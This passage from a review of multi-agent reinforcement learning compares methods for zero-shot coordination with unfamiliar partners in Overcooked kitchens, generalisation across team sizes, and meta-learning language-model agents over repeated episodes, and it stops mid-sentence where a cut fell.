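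On the five standard kitchens, CEC agents from different training runs scored higher on average than agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play or E3T, although those agents had trained on each test kitchen. On 100 other generated kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero every time. Jha and colleagues think these agents had learned sequences such as walking to the third cell from the left and interacting, which don't work when the pot is somewhere else.

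High scores between agents from different training runs could also mean that every run had learned the same convention. Jha and colleagues therefore paired agents trained by different methods and modelled a population in which better-scoring methods become more common. In both sets of kitchens, the population moved towards CEC or a fine-tuned version of it.

The fine-tuned version consists of five copies of a CEC agent, each trained further by self-play on one standard kitchen. Each copy did better than the original with unfamiliar partners in its own kitchen, but worse on the 100 generated kitchens. The extra training can therefore help when the designer knows where the agent will work, but it reduces the agent's ability to work elsewhere.

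Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring, to play with the agents in random order. CEC scored significantly higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play did. E3T scored higher than CEC but, unlike CEC, had trained on the test kitchen. The players still rated CEC as the most adaptable, most consistent and least frustrating partner. The researchers suggest that an agent may lose points by adapting to a person with a poor strategy.

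### Adding partners to the kitchens

Jha and colleagues also combined the two kinds of variety by giving CEC's partner E3T's random moves. On the five standard kitchens, the combination scored 28 points when agents from different training runs were paired, against 131 for CEC alone. On the 100 generated kitchens it scored 58, more than the fine-tuned agents' 42. They blame the extra noise in training for the combination's weak results and think it would need larger networks and more training time.

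Zhang and colleagues developed CECP, which replaces the random moves with partners that have learned to cook. In the first stage, they train several agents separately, each by self-play across generated kitchens, and save early, middle and late versions of each. Six agents supply 18 partners, and two more agents are for testing. In the second stage, they freeze the partners and train a new agent, the cooperator, with a random partner in a random kitchen.

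The cooperator has a second job in training, which is to predict what the kitchen will look like after the next step. As in MATE, a recurrent network compresses the agent's experience into a vector $z$, which the agent uses both to choose its action $a$ and to predict the next state $s'$. Training raises

$$J_{\text{CECP}}(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s'\mid z,a)\big],$$

where $J_{\text{CECP}}$ is the average reward defined above, $p$ is the probability the network gives to the state that actually follows, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction task. The network receives the agent's own action but not its partner's, so it can predict well only if $z$ helps it anticipate what the partner will do. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, scores with unfamiliar partners were clearly lower throughout training.

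In the two-goal grid task described earlier, CEC scored about half as much as CECP when the partner and goals were both new. In Overcooked, CECP beat every method it was compared with on the five standard kitchens, without having trained on them. It also beat CEC on 100 generated kitchens, where the methods trained in one kitchen failed again.

They also looked for conventions among the first-stage agents, which had trained the same way as CEC agents. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some agents carrying an onion preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Rotating a kitchen by 90 degrees doesn't change which way is clockwise, so the habit "go clockwise" still applies after the generator's rotations, as "go left" does in the door game. In one Counter Circuit situation, some agents moved left while others moved up or used the pot.

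CECP's partners, however, were less varied than those of two other methods. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the members of a population act in the same situation, with zero meaning identically. The averages over the five kitchens were 0.299 for CECP's partners, 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play's and 0.429 for those of CoMeDi, a method designed to make partners differ. CECP scored higher than both with unfamiliar partners, so its advantage can't come from partner variety alone. Training with the partners in many kitchens probably matters too.

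Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people to play in the same two kitchens as in Jha and colleagues' study. Each person played one game with each of six methods. CECP scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi, CEC, PACE and another population method called MEP. Players also rated it the best at adapting to them, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. The study did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC with people, so it does not show whether CECP would outscore an E3T agent in the kitchen where that agent trained.

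CECP agents adapt during a game, at least to their partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot holds two onions and the nearer pot on the right holds one. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the nearer pot and relies on the partner to fill the other. With a partner from early in training, it more often carries the onion to the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. A simple classifier could predict from $z$ how well trained the partner was, and its accuracy rose as the game went on. It could not do so from a CEC agent's hidden state.

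The people whom the same classifier judged most skilled also reported the most experience with Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues caution that $z$ captures broad skill more than a particular partner's intentions. They have not shown that the agent recognises a partner's convention, such as going clockwise, and switches to it.

### Other ways to get variety

A designer can also vary the kitchen and the partner together and concentrate on difficult combinations. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, You, Ha and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 kitchens and used frozen earlier versions of the agent as partners. For each partner, their method stores the kitchens where the agent and that partner scored lowest together. It then favours the partner with the lowest score in any of its stored kitchens, and often replays one of that partner's kitchens.

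Earlier methods of this kind choose tasks by regret, an estimate of how far the agent falls short of the best possible score. You and colleagues found that these methods did worse than choosing kitchens at random. Their new method, when tested with 20 people, scored highest in four of five new kitchens, but not in the hardest. They note two weaknesses in it. Combinations with low scores may be too hard to learn from, and past versions of an agent do not offer many different strategies.

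Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create different partners without changing the kitchen by varying a penalty that each partner receives for coming close to one or more chosen states. The penalty makes the partner find another way to do the job, such as walking around the other side of a counter. The agent trains on the ordinary reward, partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners.

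Kang and colleagues tested this in a game where four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must reach four different goals, which can be assigned in 24 ways. Agents trained by plain self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with unfamiliar agents. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 and 236, so training with a population of 30 partners apparently did not prepare them for most of the assignments. Agents trained with state blocking scored 982 and 957.

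Kang and colleagues ran the official CEC code in Overcooked and got a less favourable result than Jha and colleagues did. The table gives each method's average score when its agents from different training runs are paired.

| Kitchen | Plain self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | E3T | CEC | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 38 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 98 | 175 | 316 |
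| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 165 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 105 | 81 | 160 |

CEC scored below Fictitious Co-Play in three of the four kitchens. If Kang and colleagues kept the standard kitchens out of CEC's training, as Jha and colleagues did, CEC had the harder task, since the other methods trained in the kitchen where they were tested. Kang and colleagues also tuned state blocking separately for each kitchen.

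E3T's ranking varies just as much. It did worse than Fictitious Co-Play in all four kitchens here, but better when paired with people in Jha and colleagues' study. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), E3T beat every other baseline, including PACE, and lost only to the paper's own method. Rankings of these methods depend heavily on who trained them and how, and small differences between the methods mean little.

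### What the games with people show

The four studies with people differ in how familiar the kitchens were to the agents.

| Study | People | Test kitchens | Highest score | Best rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | 80 | Two, new to CEC but not to its main rivals | E3T | CEC |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | The same two, new to CEC and CECP only | CECP | CECP |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | Five, familiar to state blocking | State blocking | State blocking |
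| You and colleagues | 20 | Five, new to every method | Their method, in four of five | Their method |

Each of the four studies tested its researchers' own method, which came first in every column except the scores in Jha and colleagues' study. As their result shows, the method with the best rating may not have the best score, so designers have to decide how much each matters.

Collisions may explain part of that difference. CEC agents bumped into people less often than any other kind of agent in the study, and they tended to get out of the way even when this lost them points. Jha and colleagues suggest that training in varied kitchens taught the agents to avoid collisions as a general norm, one that works in many kitchens and with many partners.

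The idea is plausible because waiting for a partner to pass works with almost any partner, whichever way they walk. Stepping aside is less general, because two agents that step to the same side still collide. Agents trained with one partner in one kitchen do not seem to learn the general habit of waiting. In Luo and Li's experiment, training made agents obstruct unfamiliar partners more often.

The evidence that varied kitchens produce this habit is weaker. Kang and colleagues' state-blocking agents, trained in one kitchen with varied partners, had the fewest collisions in their study. They counted collisions per delivery, which is the fairer measure because an agent that hangs back will rarely collide but may also deliver little. Jha and colleagues reported the average number of collisions, and CEC also delivered less than E3T, so it is hard to separate avoiding collisions from delivering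 less.

### Unfamiliar states or incompatible conventions

Jha and colleagues conclude that training in varied environments can improve cooperation with new partners more than training with varied partners in one environment. Zhang and colleagues agree that varied environments help but find that agents still form conventions. Another explanation is that many failures in Overcooked have little to do with conventions and happen because the agent ends up in situations it has never seen.

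In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) played with published agents in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, and put plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they had learned every step needed to make soup.

In one two-player game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the number is even for one animal and odd for the other, and Bob has to guess the animal. Bob can always work out the answer from the number, so he and Alice don't need to agree on anything beforehand. Agents trained together by self-play still failed with strangers, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly every time with every Alice.

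A test of this explanation in Overcooked used ten agents trained by self-play in each kitchen and changed only where the episodes started. Ten times during training, all the agents played each other, and every tenth state was saved. Each agent then continued its self-play from those states, so it encountered situations that other agents had produced but never trained with those agents.

| Kitchen | Own partner, standard | Strangers, standard | Own partner, added states | Strangers, added states |
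|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

In Forced Coordination, the added states nearly closed the gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners. In Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, they more than doubled the score with unfamiliar partners. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap comes largely from unfamiliar states and that the original Overcooked is a poor test of coordination.

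That conclusion is too strong for the last two kitchens. The gap was still 44 points in Counter Circuit, down from 104, and 71 in Coordination Ring, down from 118. These are also the kitchens where Zhang and colleagues found agents with different habits. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from conventions, although ten rounds of added states may also have missed some situations.

Wider state coverage could explain CEC's success. Its generator places objects and cooks at random, which puts the agent in many unfamiliar situations, just as the added states do. The agent would then recover when a stranger did something unusual, and its score with strangers would rise even if it had learned nothing about cooperating. Jha and colleagues' comparison of CEC with Fictitious Co-Play can't rule this out, because Fictitious Co-Play also covers a limited range of states.

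The result on Zhang and colleagues' grid task is harder to explain this way, because CEC had trained with goals all over a small grid and still lost points with a new partner. CEC's drop in the four-solution version of Dual Destination is also harder to explain this way.

### Kitchens with private information

In the original Overcooked, each cook can see everything, so a capable agent can in principle work out what to do without learning anything from its partner. Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 to change this. Each cook sees only the area around it, the recipe varies, and only one cook can see which recipe is wanted. A limited view alone would not be enough to make a cook need information from its partner, since it could often find or infer what it can't see.

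The kitchens are of three kinds, each with a simple and a larger version. In "Demo Cook", the cook who knows the recipe can show it by putting the right ingredients in a pot. In "Grounded Coordination", the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that reveals it to the other cook, for a points penalty. In "Test-Time Protocol", the cooks have no such button but learn whether each delivery was correct, so they have to agree on signals as they play. Wrong deliveries lose points, so scores can be negative.

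Fictitious Co-Play, self-play with added states, and Other-Play (which prevents agents from relying on arbitrary distinctions) all performed poorly with unfamiliar partners. The table includes the first two, and its last column gives results from a different approach.

| Kitchen | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, strangers | Added states, strangers | Fictitious Co-Play, strangers | Written by Claude Fable 5.1, strangers |
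|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 1 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 60 | 13 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 46 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | 6 | 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | 6 | 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | 23 | 218 |

Added states helped a good deal in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, but the self-play agents had a different problem in these kitchens. They had invented signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, that unfamiliar partners did not understand. With those partners, the agents stood still or kept delivering the wrong dish.

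The last column comes from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026). They gave a language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a description of the game and the kitchen and asked it to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. The model had up to two hours to test and revise its program, but only by playing it with a copy of itself. The finished program ran without the model. Six independent runs, each with a differently worded prompt, produced programs that worked well together in all six kitchens.

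Programs written by different companies' models also cooperated well, and the strongest models did best. Chirra and colleagues tested the models for prior knowledge of the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, but its programs still beat every earlier method in each kitchen when paired with unfamiliar partners. The two Claude models named all six, though neither could reconstruct a kitchen exactly.

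These results show that strangers can solve the private-information kitchens, so the trained agents' low scores are not because the tasks are impossible. The language models probably start with similar ideas about what a cook means by putting an onion in a pot, as two people would, while agents trained from scratch have to invent such meanings. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that shared knowledge from training may help the programs cooperate.

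Unlike most of the trained agents, some of the programs also signal which convention they will use, detect when the partner departs from it, and settle on a new one. However, a model has to write a separate program for every kitchen, whereas a CEC agent can start working in a new kitchen immediately.

### What would settle the disagreement

None of these studies compares CEC with self-play from added states in the same kitchens, which would be the most direct test of the unfamiliar-states explanation. If that self-play did as well as CEC with unfamiliar partners, unfamiliar states would be enough to explain CEC's advantage in a familiar kitchen. CEC would still have the advantage of working in new kitchens.

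Kitchens with private information would be a better test of cooperation, provided the generator also varied who sees the recipe and where. If CEC mainly teaches agents to cope with unfamiliar states, its agents should still invent private signals in these kitchens and fail with strangers. CECP agents should do better because they would meet several sets of signals in training. If CEC agents still worked well with strangers, that would be good evidence that they had learned a general skill of cooperating.

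The closest existing test is Jha and colleagues' version of Dual Destination in which each agent sees only the nine cells around it. CEC scored 0.74 with unfamiliar partners in new environments, compared with 0.61 for the population method and 0.03 for plain self-play. But an agent in that game can find the targets by walking around, so it never needs information that only its partner has. Zhang and colleagues name partly visible kitchens as a next step for CECP.

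Researchers would also need to test agents in a new kitchen with partners that follow clearly different conventions, such as one that always goes clockwise and one that always goes anticlockwise. An agent that adapts should match its partner's direction within a few steps. Average scores over many partners may not show whether it does, because coping well with poor cooks may raise the average just as much.

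Even a clear result would apply only within one game. Jha et al. and Zhang et al. define a new environment as a new starting state with the same actions, dynamics and reward. Three onions make a soup worth 20 points in every generated kitchen, so an agent that has learned this can use it wherever the pot stands. No result in these kitchens shows that an agent could use its partner's behaviour to learn a new recipe, a new scoring rule or a different game.

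## New team sizes and task variants within one game

Jha and colleagues' generator varied the positions of the counters and pots, but every kitchen had two cooks. Adding a third cook can stop a trained policy from running, because its network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. In a StarCraft battle, each soldier observes the other soldiers and can attack any enemy in view, so a larger battle needs more inputs and more possible actions. Hu and colleagues add that the problem often starts in training, where many methods use a central network that expects a fixed set of agents.

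### One network for any team

The simplest remedy is padding. The designer sets a maximum team size, gives every possible agent a slot in the input, and fills the slots of absent agents with zeros. If the door game allowed up to four agents, a pair would leave two slots empty. Masking excludes the empty slots from the training loss, so the network doesn't learn to choose actions for absent agents. Shuffling randomly reassigns agents to slots at each training update. Without it, pairs would always fill the first two slots, and the network would learn nothing about the other two until it encountered a larger team.

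Another remedy is to describe each thing an agent sees with the same few features, such as position and velocity. A transformer can read any number of these descriptions, and averaging over them gives a summary of fixed size. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this design to train one network on several StarCraft battles at once, with teams of three to ten. The network won more often than agents trained on each battle separately with other methods. Its agents could also message each other, so multi-task training may not explain the whole gain. Zhu and colleagues tested the network only on the battles used in training, not on new team sizes.

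### Thirty-four new tasks in four games

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained on 28 tasks and tested on 34 others, with three random seeds. In RWARE, warehouse robots fetch shelves, and a collision ends the episode. SMAX is a simplified StarCraft battle. In Connector, each agent draws a path between two points and cannot cross a path already on the board. In LBF, agents of different strengths gather food, and some items need several agents.

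The networks learned offline, from recorded play alone. The recordings for each training task came from a system as it learned that task, so they include both poor and good play. Three learning methods used the same type of network. One imitates the recordings, while Oryx and CQL also estimate which recorded actions led to more reward.

One network controls the whole team and chooses the agents' actions in turn:

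$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_n\mid\tau)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\pi(a_k\mid\tau,a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}).$$

Here $\tau$ is what all the agents have observed so far, and $a_k$ is the action of the $k$-th agent. In the door game, the second agent would know which door the first had just chosen and could always match it. Incompatible conventions therefore can't arise within a team, and the results don't show how well agents would coordinate with unfamiliar partners.

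The gains below are the largest on the test tasks from training networks on several tasks instead of one, averaged over the three methods. The last three columns give the score on the test tasks after training on the full set, where 1 is the best score the recorded system reached when it trained on the test task itself.

| Game | Team sizes in training | Team sizes in testing | Gain over one task | Oryx | CQL | Imitation |
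|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE | 2–8 | 16–32 | 5.4 times | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| SMAX | 3–10 | 4–13 | 3.2 times | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Connector | 3–13 | 18–45 | 2.9 times | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| LBF | 2–5 | 3–8 | 1.3 times | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The largest gain, 5.4 times, is in RWARE, the game with the lowest scores. The three methods average 0.54 there, so a network trained on one task would score roughly 0.1. In LBF the same rough calculation gives 0.55, which left less room to improve.

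Connector's largest test team is more than three times the size of any in training, which looks like the most impressive extrapolation, but its boards grew along with the teams. The largest training board has 117 cells per agent and the largest test board has 115, so each agent meets about as much crowding in testing as in training. Crowding changed much more in RWARE, where the medium warehouse had two or eight robots in training and 16 or 32 in testing. With two robots, the network sent them quickly around the warehouse to search. With 32, it moved robots that had finished a delivery into a corner, out of the others' way, although it had never trained with that many.

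### More tasks, more data and larger networks

Scores on the RWARE test tasks rose almost steadily as Hidaoui and colleagues added training tasks, even while scores on the training tasks fell. They attribute the fall to a network too small for so many difficult tasks. In LBF, however, CQL got worse with more training tasks, and they suspect that the recordings it learned from contained too much expert play.

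More recordings of the same tasks did little to improve scores on new tasks. With all eight RWARE training tasks, increasing the dataset from about 48 million steps to about 246 million improved scores on the training tasks, but scores on the test tasks levelled off. Using only the better recordings, from the last third of each learning run, also helped mainly on the training tasks.

Larger networks improved both. In RWARE, scores rose as the network grew from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters, whereas earlier work on single tasks had found the smallest of these sizes best. In the other three games, scores levelled off at much smaller network sizes.

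Training details mattered nearly as much. Drawing each training batch from one random task instead of an even mix of tasks lowered RWARE test scores by about 37 per cent. Removing masking and shuffling lowered them by about 16 per cent.

Hidaoui and colleagues also prove a bound that fits this pattern. Let $z$ be a new task and $z'$ the most similar training task. Then

$$J_z(\pi^*_z)-J_z(\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon+2L\,d(z,z').$$

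The left side is how far the trained policy $\pi$ falls short of the best policy for the new task. On the right, $\varepsilon$ is its largest shortfall on any training task, $d$ is the distance between two tasks, and $L$ limits how much any policy's score can change per unit of distance. The factor of two appears because the bound moves two policies between tasks. The trained policy's score drops by at most $L\,d$ from $z'$ to $z$. The score of the best policy for $z$ drops by at most $L\,d$ from $z$ to $z'$, where it can't exceed the score of that task's own best policy. More data or a larger network can reduce $\varepsilon$, but reducing $d$ requires more varied training tasks.

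The evidence for this explanation is weak. Hidaoui and colleagues couldn't compute $d$, so they described each task by two numbers, such as its counts of robots and shelves. They found that the nearest training task got closer as they added tasks, but adding tasks can never increase that distance. They also acknowledge that the assumption behind $L$ may fail when tasks change abruptly. In a warehouse, extra robots might have little effect on performance until the aisles fill up and collisions start to end every episode.

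This is multi-task training without an adaptation step. The network has memory of earlier steps but no task label, so it has to infer the situation from the agents' observations. Each recorded system had learned a single task, so the recordings contain no examples of agents finding out which task they are in. The three methods together still reached 54 to 83 per cent of the score of a system trained on the test task, depending on the game. A meta-learned agent would have to beat these scores to justify its outer loop, and Hidaoui and colleagues didn't test one.

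### Copying a policy to a larger team

A policy trained with only one team size sometimes works with others. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) trains a team of four agents to collect objects in assigned areas, then gives one of their four policies to every agent in teams of three, four and five. Compared with teams whose agents had learned individual policies, reward rose by 12.56 per cent with three agents but fell by 7.07 per cent with four and 3.60 per cent with five. The loss with four agents comes from giving them all the same policy, since the team size had not changed.

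*Learning to Contest* (2026) found that crowding can make a larger team much harder for a policy trained on six agents that had to share resources fairly. With 24 agents, unfairness was 1.85 when there was little competition for the resources and 8.8 when competition was heavy, on a scale where 24 would mean that every agent always gave way. Training on teams of 4, 6, 8 and 12 helped only when competition was low, and rescaling the inputs so that they didn't depend on team size left unfairness at 9.2. Training on varied team sizes is therefore not enough if the added agents also change what good play requires.

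### Reusing what one agent learned alone

A designer can also reuse skills that have nothing to do with teams. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *MATES*, first train a single agent to do a job alone, such as finding its way through a map. They then freeze that policy and train a small network, the adapter, in the multi-agent game:

$$a_i\sim\pi_{\text{solo}}\big(\cdot\mid C_\phi(o_i,N_i)\big).$$

The adapter $C_\phi$ receives agent $i$'s observation $o_i$ and information about its neighbours $N_i$, and produces an altered observation in the format that the solo policy expects. It might make the policy wait for another robot by showing it an obstacle. Training changes only the adapter and, in one version, the last layer of the network that estimates future reward. Together these have 3.5 to 7.3 per cent as many parameters as the full network.

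Abboud and Gal trained MATES, their method for adapting a solo policy to teamwork, with 64 agents in a pathfinding game and with eight in two robot games, then tested other team sizes without further training. The adapted policy's advantage over the unadapted solo policy generally grew with team size. When they replaced the solo policy with a frozen random network, the adapter recovered only limited performance, so the solo skill matters. In the abstract, they claim that MATES consistently beats training from scratch, but in the results section they call the two methods "competitive" and find no consistent winner.

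The method needs a task that makes sense for a single agent, and the adapter can produce only behaviour that the solo policy already has for some observation. In the door game, the method would have no solo behaviour to reuse, because an agent alone has no one to match.

### A library of skills

*Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents COMAD, a method that learns tasks one after another from recordings and builds a library of skills. All tasks share the main part of the network, and each skill set has its own small output network, called a head. Before learning a new task, COMAD estimates how familiar the task's situations are from earlier tasks. It reuses the most familiar head if the estimate passes a threshold and otherwise adds a new one.

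COMAD used five heads for one sequence of eight StarCraft battles, which started with three marines a side and ended with 13 against 15. It reused the three-marine head for four marines, and the five-against-six head for seven against eight. With the five-against-six head, COMAD won nearly 30 per cent of the seven-against-eight battles before any training on them. As it then learned the new battle, its win rate in five against six also rose from about 60 to about 80 per cent.

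The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over every task in the sequence after training on the last one. The scores are win rates for the marines and scaled returns for navigation, in which two to five agents must each reach a landmark. "Expert" recordings come from well-trained agents and "medium" ones from agents about half as good.

| Tasks | COMAD | New head every time | All tasks at once | Restarted for each task | Fine-tuned in turn |
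|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines, expert | 94.1 | 92.5 | 48.6 | 53.8 | 53.7 |
| Navigation, expert | 78.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| Navigation, medium | 47.1 | 33.3 | 32.3 | 59.5 | 60.7 |
| Average of 15 datasets | 64.3 | 59.8 | 47.7 | 30.1 | 25.3 |

These scores depend on both remembering old tasks and transferring to new ones. The restarted policy forgets everything at each change of task, which explains much of its low average. Comparing COMAD with the method that gives every task a new head better shows what reuse adds. In the marine battles, COMAD leads that method by less than two points, so most of its advantage comes from keeping the tasks separate.

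Training on all tasks at once did much worse in Xiao and colleagues' study than in Hidaoui and colleagues' study. Part of the difference may be because Xiao and colleagues used only 2,000 recorded episodes per task and far smaller networks. Larger networks helped in Hidaoui and colleagues' study.

### When earlier training does harm

Negative transfer means that an agent does worse on a new task than if it had trained from scratch. *ASALT* (Akula, Perepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in StarCraft. LA-QTransformer, an earlier method for teams of changing size, was transferred from a battle of ten marines against 11 to a map called corridor. It learned more slowly than training from scratch and ended with a win rate of 0.71, compared with 0.89. In a second transfer, from three marines to a mixed army, it reached 0.46, compared with 0.68 from scratch. But Akula and colleagues elsewhere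 report 0.62 and 0.66 for the same transfer, so the size of that loss is uncertain.

They suggest that conflicting habits are the cause. Three marines do best by hitting and running, while on another map the best tactic is to concentrate fire and retreat at the right moment. ASALT tries to avoid this problem by training a new network for the new task that can draw on the frozen old ones. Adapters convert the new observations to the old networks' input size.

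On both harmful transfers, ASALT's final performance was about the same as that of training from scratch. Its advantage is faster learning. Going from three marines a side to eight, ASALT reached 80 per cent of its final reward in 54,000 steps, compared with 510,000 from scratch, but the final win rates were 0.82 for ASALT and 0.80 from scratch.

Plain fine-tuning can also hurt performance. Xiao and colleagues compared each method's learning curve with that of a policy restarted for each task. Across the 15 datasets, fine-tuning averaged 5.1 points below this baseline, while COMAD averaged 13.3 points above it. Fine-tuning did worst, at 46 points below, in an LBF sequence where only the food's position changed. Two methods that relied on a fixed skill library, learned from the first one or two tasks, averaged 18.2 and 15.7 points below the baseline.

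In navigation with medium recordings, COMAD scored 47.1 with its own library, while restarting the policy scored 59.5. The restarted policy had last trained with five agents, so its scores with two, three and four agents are zero-shot. On average, it scored much higher than the policies trained on recordings of those smaller teams.

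## Language-model agents: adapting over repeated games and carrying skills to other domains

Most agents in the previous sections started from random parameters, so anything they carried to a new task had to come from earlier tasks. A language model starts with what it learned from predicting large amounts of text, including the rules of many games. When it plays, it reads a written description of the situation, writes out some reasoning and names an action. Like the recurrent meta-learners, it adapts from memory, but its memory is the text in its context window, the stretch it can read at once.

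Some researchers train language-model agents to improve over repeated attempts at the same game. Others train them on small games, hoping the skills will carry over to non-game tasks such as mathematics.

### Several attempts in one context

LaMer, a method from Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gives the agent up to three episodes of the same task and stops after the first success. After each failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The transcript and the reflection stay in the context, so writing and reading them is the inner loop. The outer loop is reinforcement learning on the model's parameters. It credits an action at step $t$ of episode $n$ with

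$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m>n}\gamma^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}.$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of its own episode, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole return of a later episode $m$, and $\gamma$ is 0.6 by default. If a success is worth 1 and there is no discounting within episodes, an agent that fails twice and then succeeds earns 0.36 for its actions in the first episode, 0.6 in the second and 1 in the third. A failed attempt that uncovers something useful therefore earns credit that ordinary reinforcement learning would not give it. The reflections also earn credit from the reward in the following episode.

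Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, on tasks without a second player. In Sokoban the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and in WebShop it looks for a product in a simulated online shop. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent solved within one attempt or within three. The comparison agent learned with the strongest ordinary reinforcement-learning method they tried.

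| Task | Ordinary, one attempt | Ordinary, three attempts | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and WebShop, the LaMer agent starts behind the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and overtakes it, much as the meta-learned robot with failing legs did. But the share of tasks solved within a given number of attempts can't fall as attempts are added, and it rises even for an agent that learns nothing, provided its attempts differ. If every Minesweeper board gave the agent the same 44.1 per cent chance, three independent attempts would solve 82.5 per cent of boards, more than LaMer solved. Real boards vary in difficulty, so independent attempts would gain less, but the rise from 44.1 to 74.4 per cent is still weak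 evidence of learning by itself. Jiang and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning made the agent's attempts much more alike, which helps to explain why extra attempts helped it so little.

The comparison of different memories is more informative. With only transcripts in its context, LaMer solved 34.8 per cent of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts, fewer than ordinary training did. With only reflections it solved 56.4 per cent, and with both 55.9 per cent. Reflections alone also did best in the other two tasks. This small model evidently found a short written lesson easier to use than a full record of its moves.

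LaMer also outperformed ordinary training on some new tasks. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer agents succeeded in 81.0 per cent of tasks that involved cooling an object and 50.2 per cent of those that involved placing two objects, compared with 58.1 and 36.0 per cent after ordinary training. Both kinds of test chore closely resemble the training chores, which included heating an object and placing a single one.

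Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tried a much bigger change. Their method, ORBIT, keeps the raw transcript of earlier episodes in the context and doesn't ask the agent to write a reflection. The reward is the number of successful episodes out of three. Training used five games: Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed tendencies. The test games were Maze, where the agent sees only the cells around it, and Mastermind, where it must deduce a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses.

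For a model with eight billion parameters, Lin and colleagues report the success rate in the third episode alone, which does not rise automatically with more attempts.

| Test game | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Mastermind | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

In Maze, ordinary training accounts for about two thirds of ORBIT's gain. In Mastermind, ordinary training slightly lowered the untrained model's score while ORBIT more than doubled it, so learning to use earlier episodes made the difference. A larger, 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a commercial model that newer ones have since surpassed.

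This is adaptation to new rules, actions and goals, whereas Beck and colleagues judged in 2023 that meta-learning worked mainly on narrow task distributions. The language model's background knowledge probably explains much of the difference. Its pretraining text very likely included descriptions of Mastermind, so the five training games only had to teach it to use its transcript. The instructions also told it that every episode repeated the same task. However, neither test game has a co-player, and rock-paper-scissors is the only training game in which the agent had to work out an opponent's habits.

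### A reward for improving between games

*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to opponents. The agent plays three games in a row against one opponent from a pool, without being told which one. After each game, it writes a reflection that stays in its context. The Tic-Tac-Toe pool contains players that search ahead, players that favour certain patterns, and players that move at random. The pool for Kuhn Poker, a game with three cards and a single bet, contains conservative, aggressive and intermediate players.

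MAGE differs from LaMer mainly in its reward. For game $n$ the agent receives

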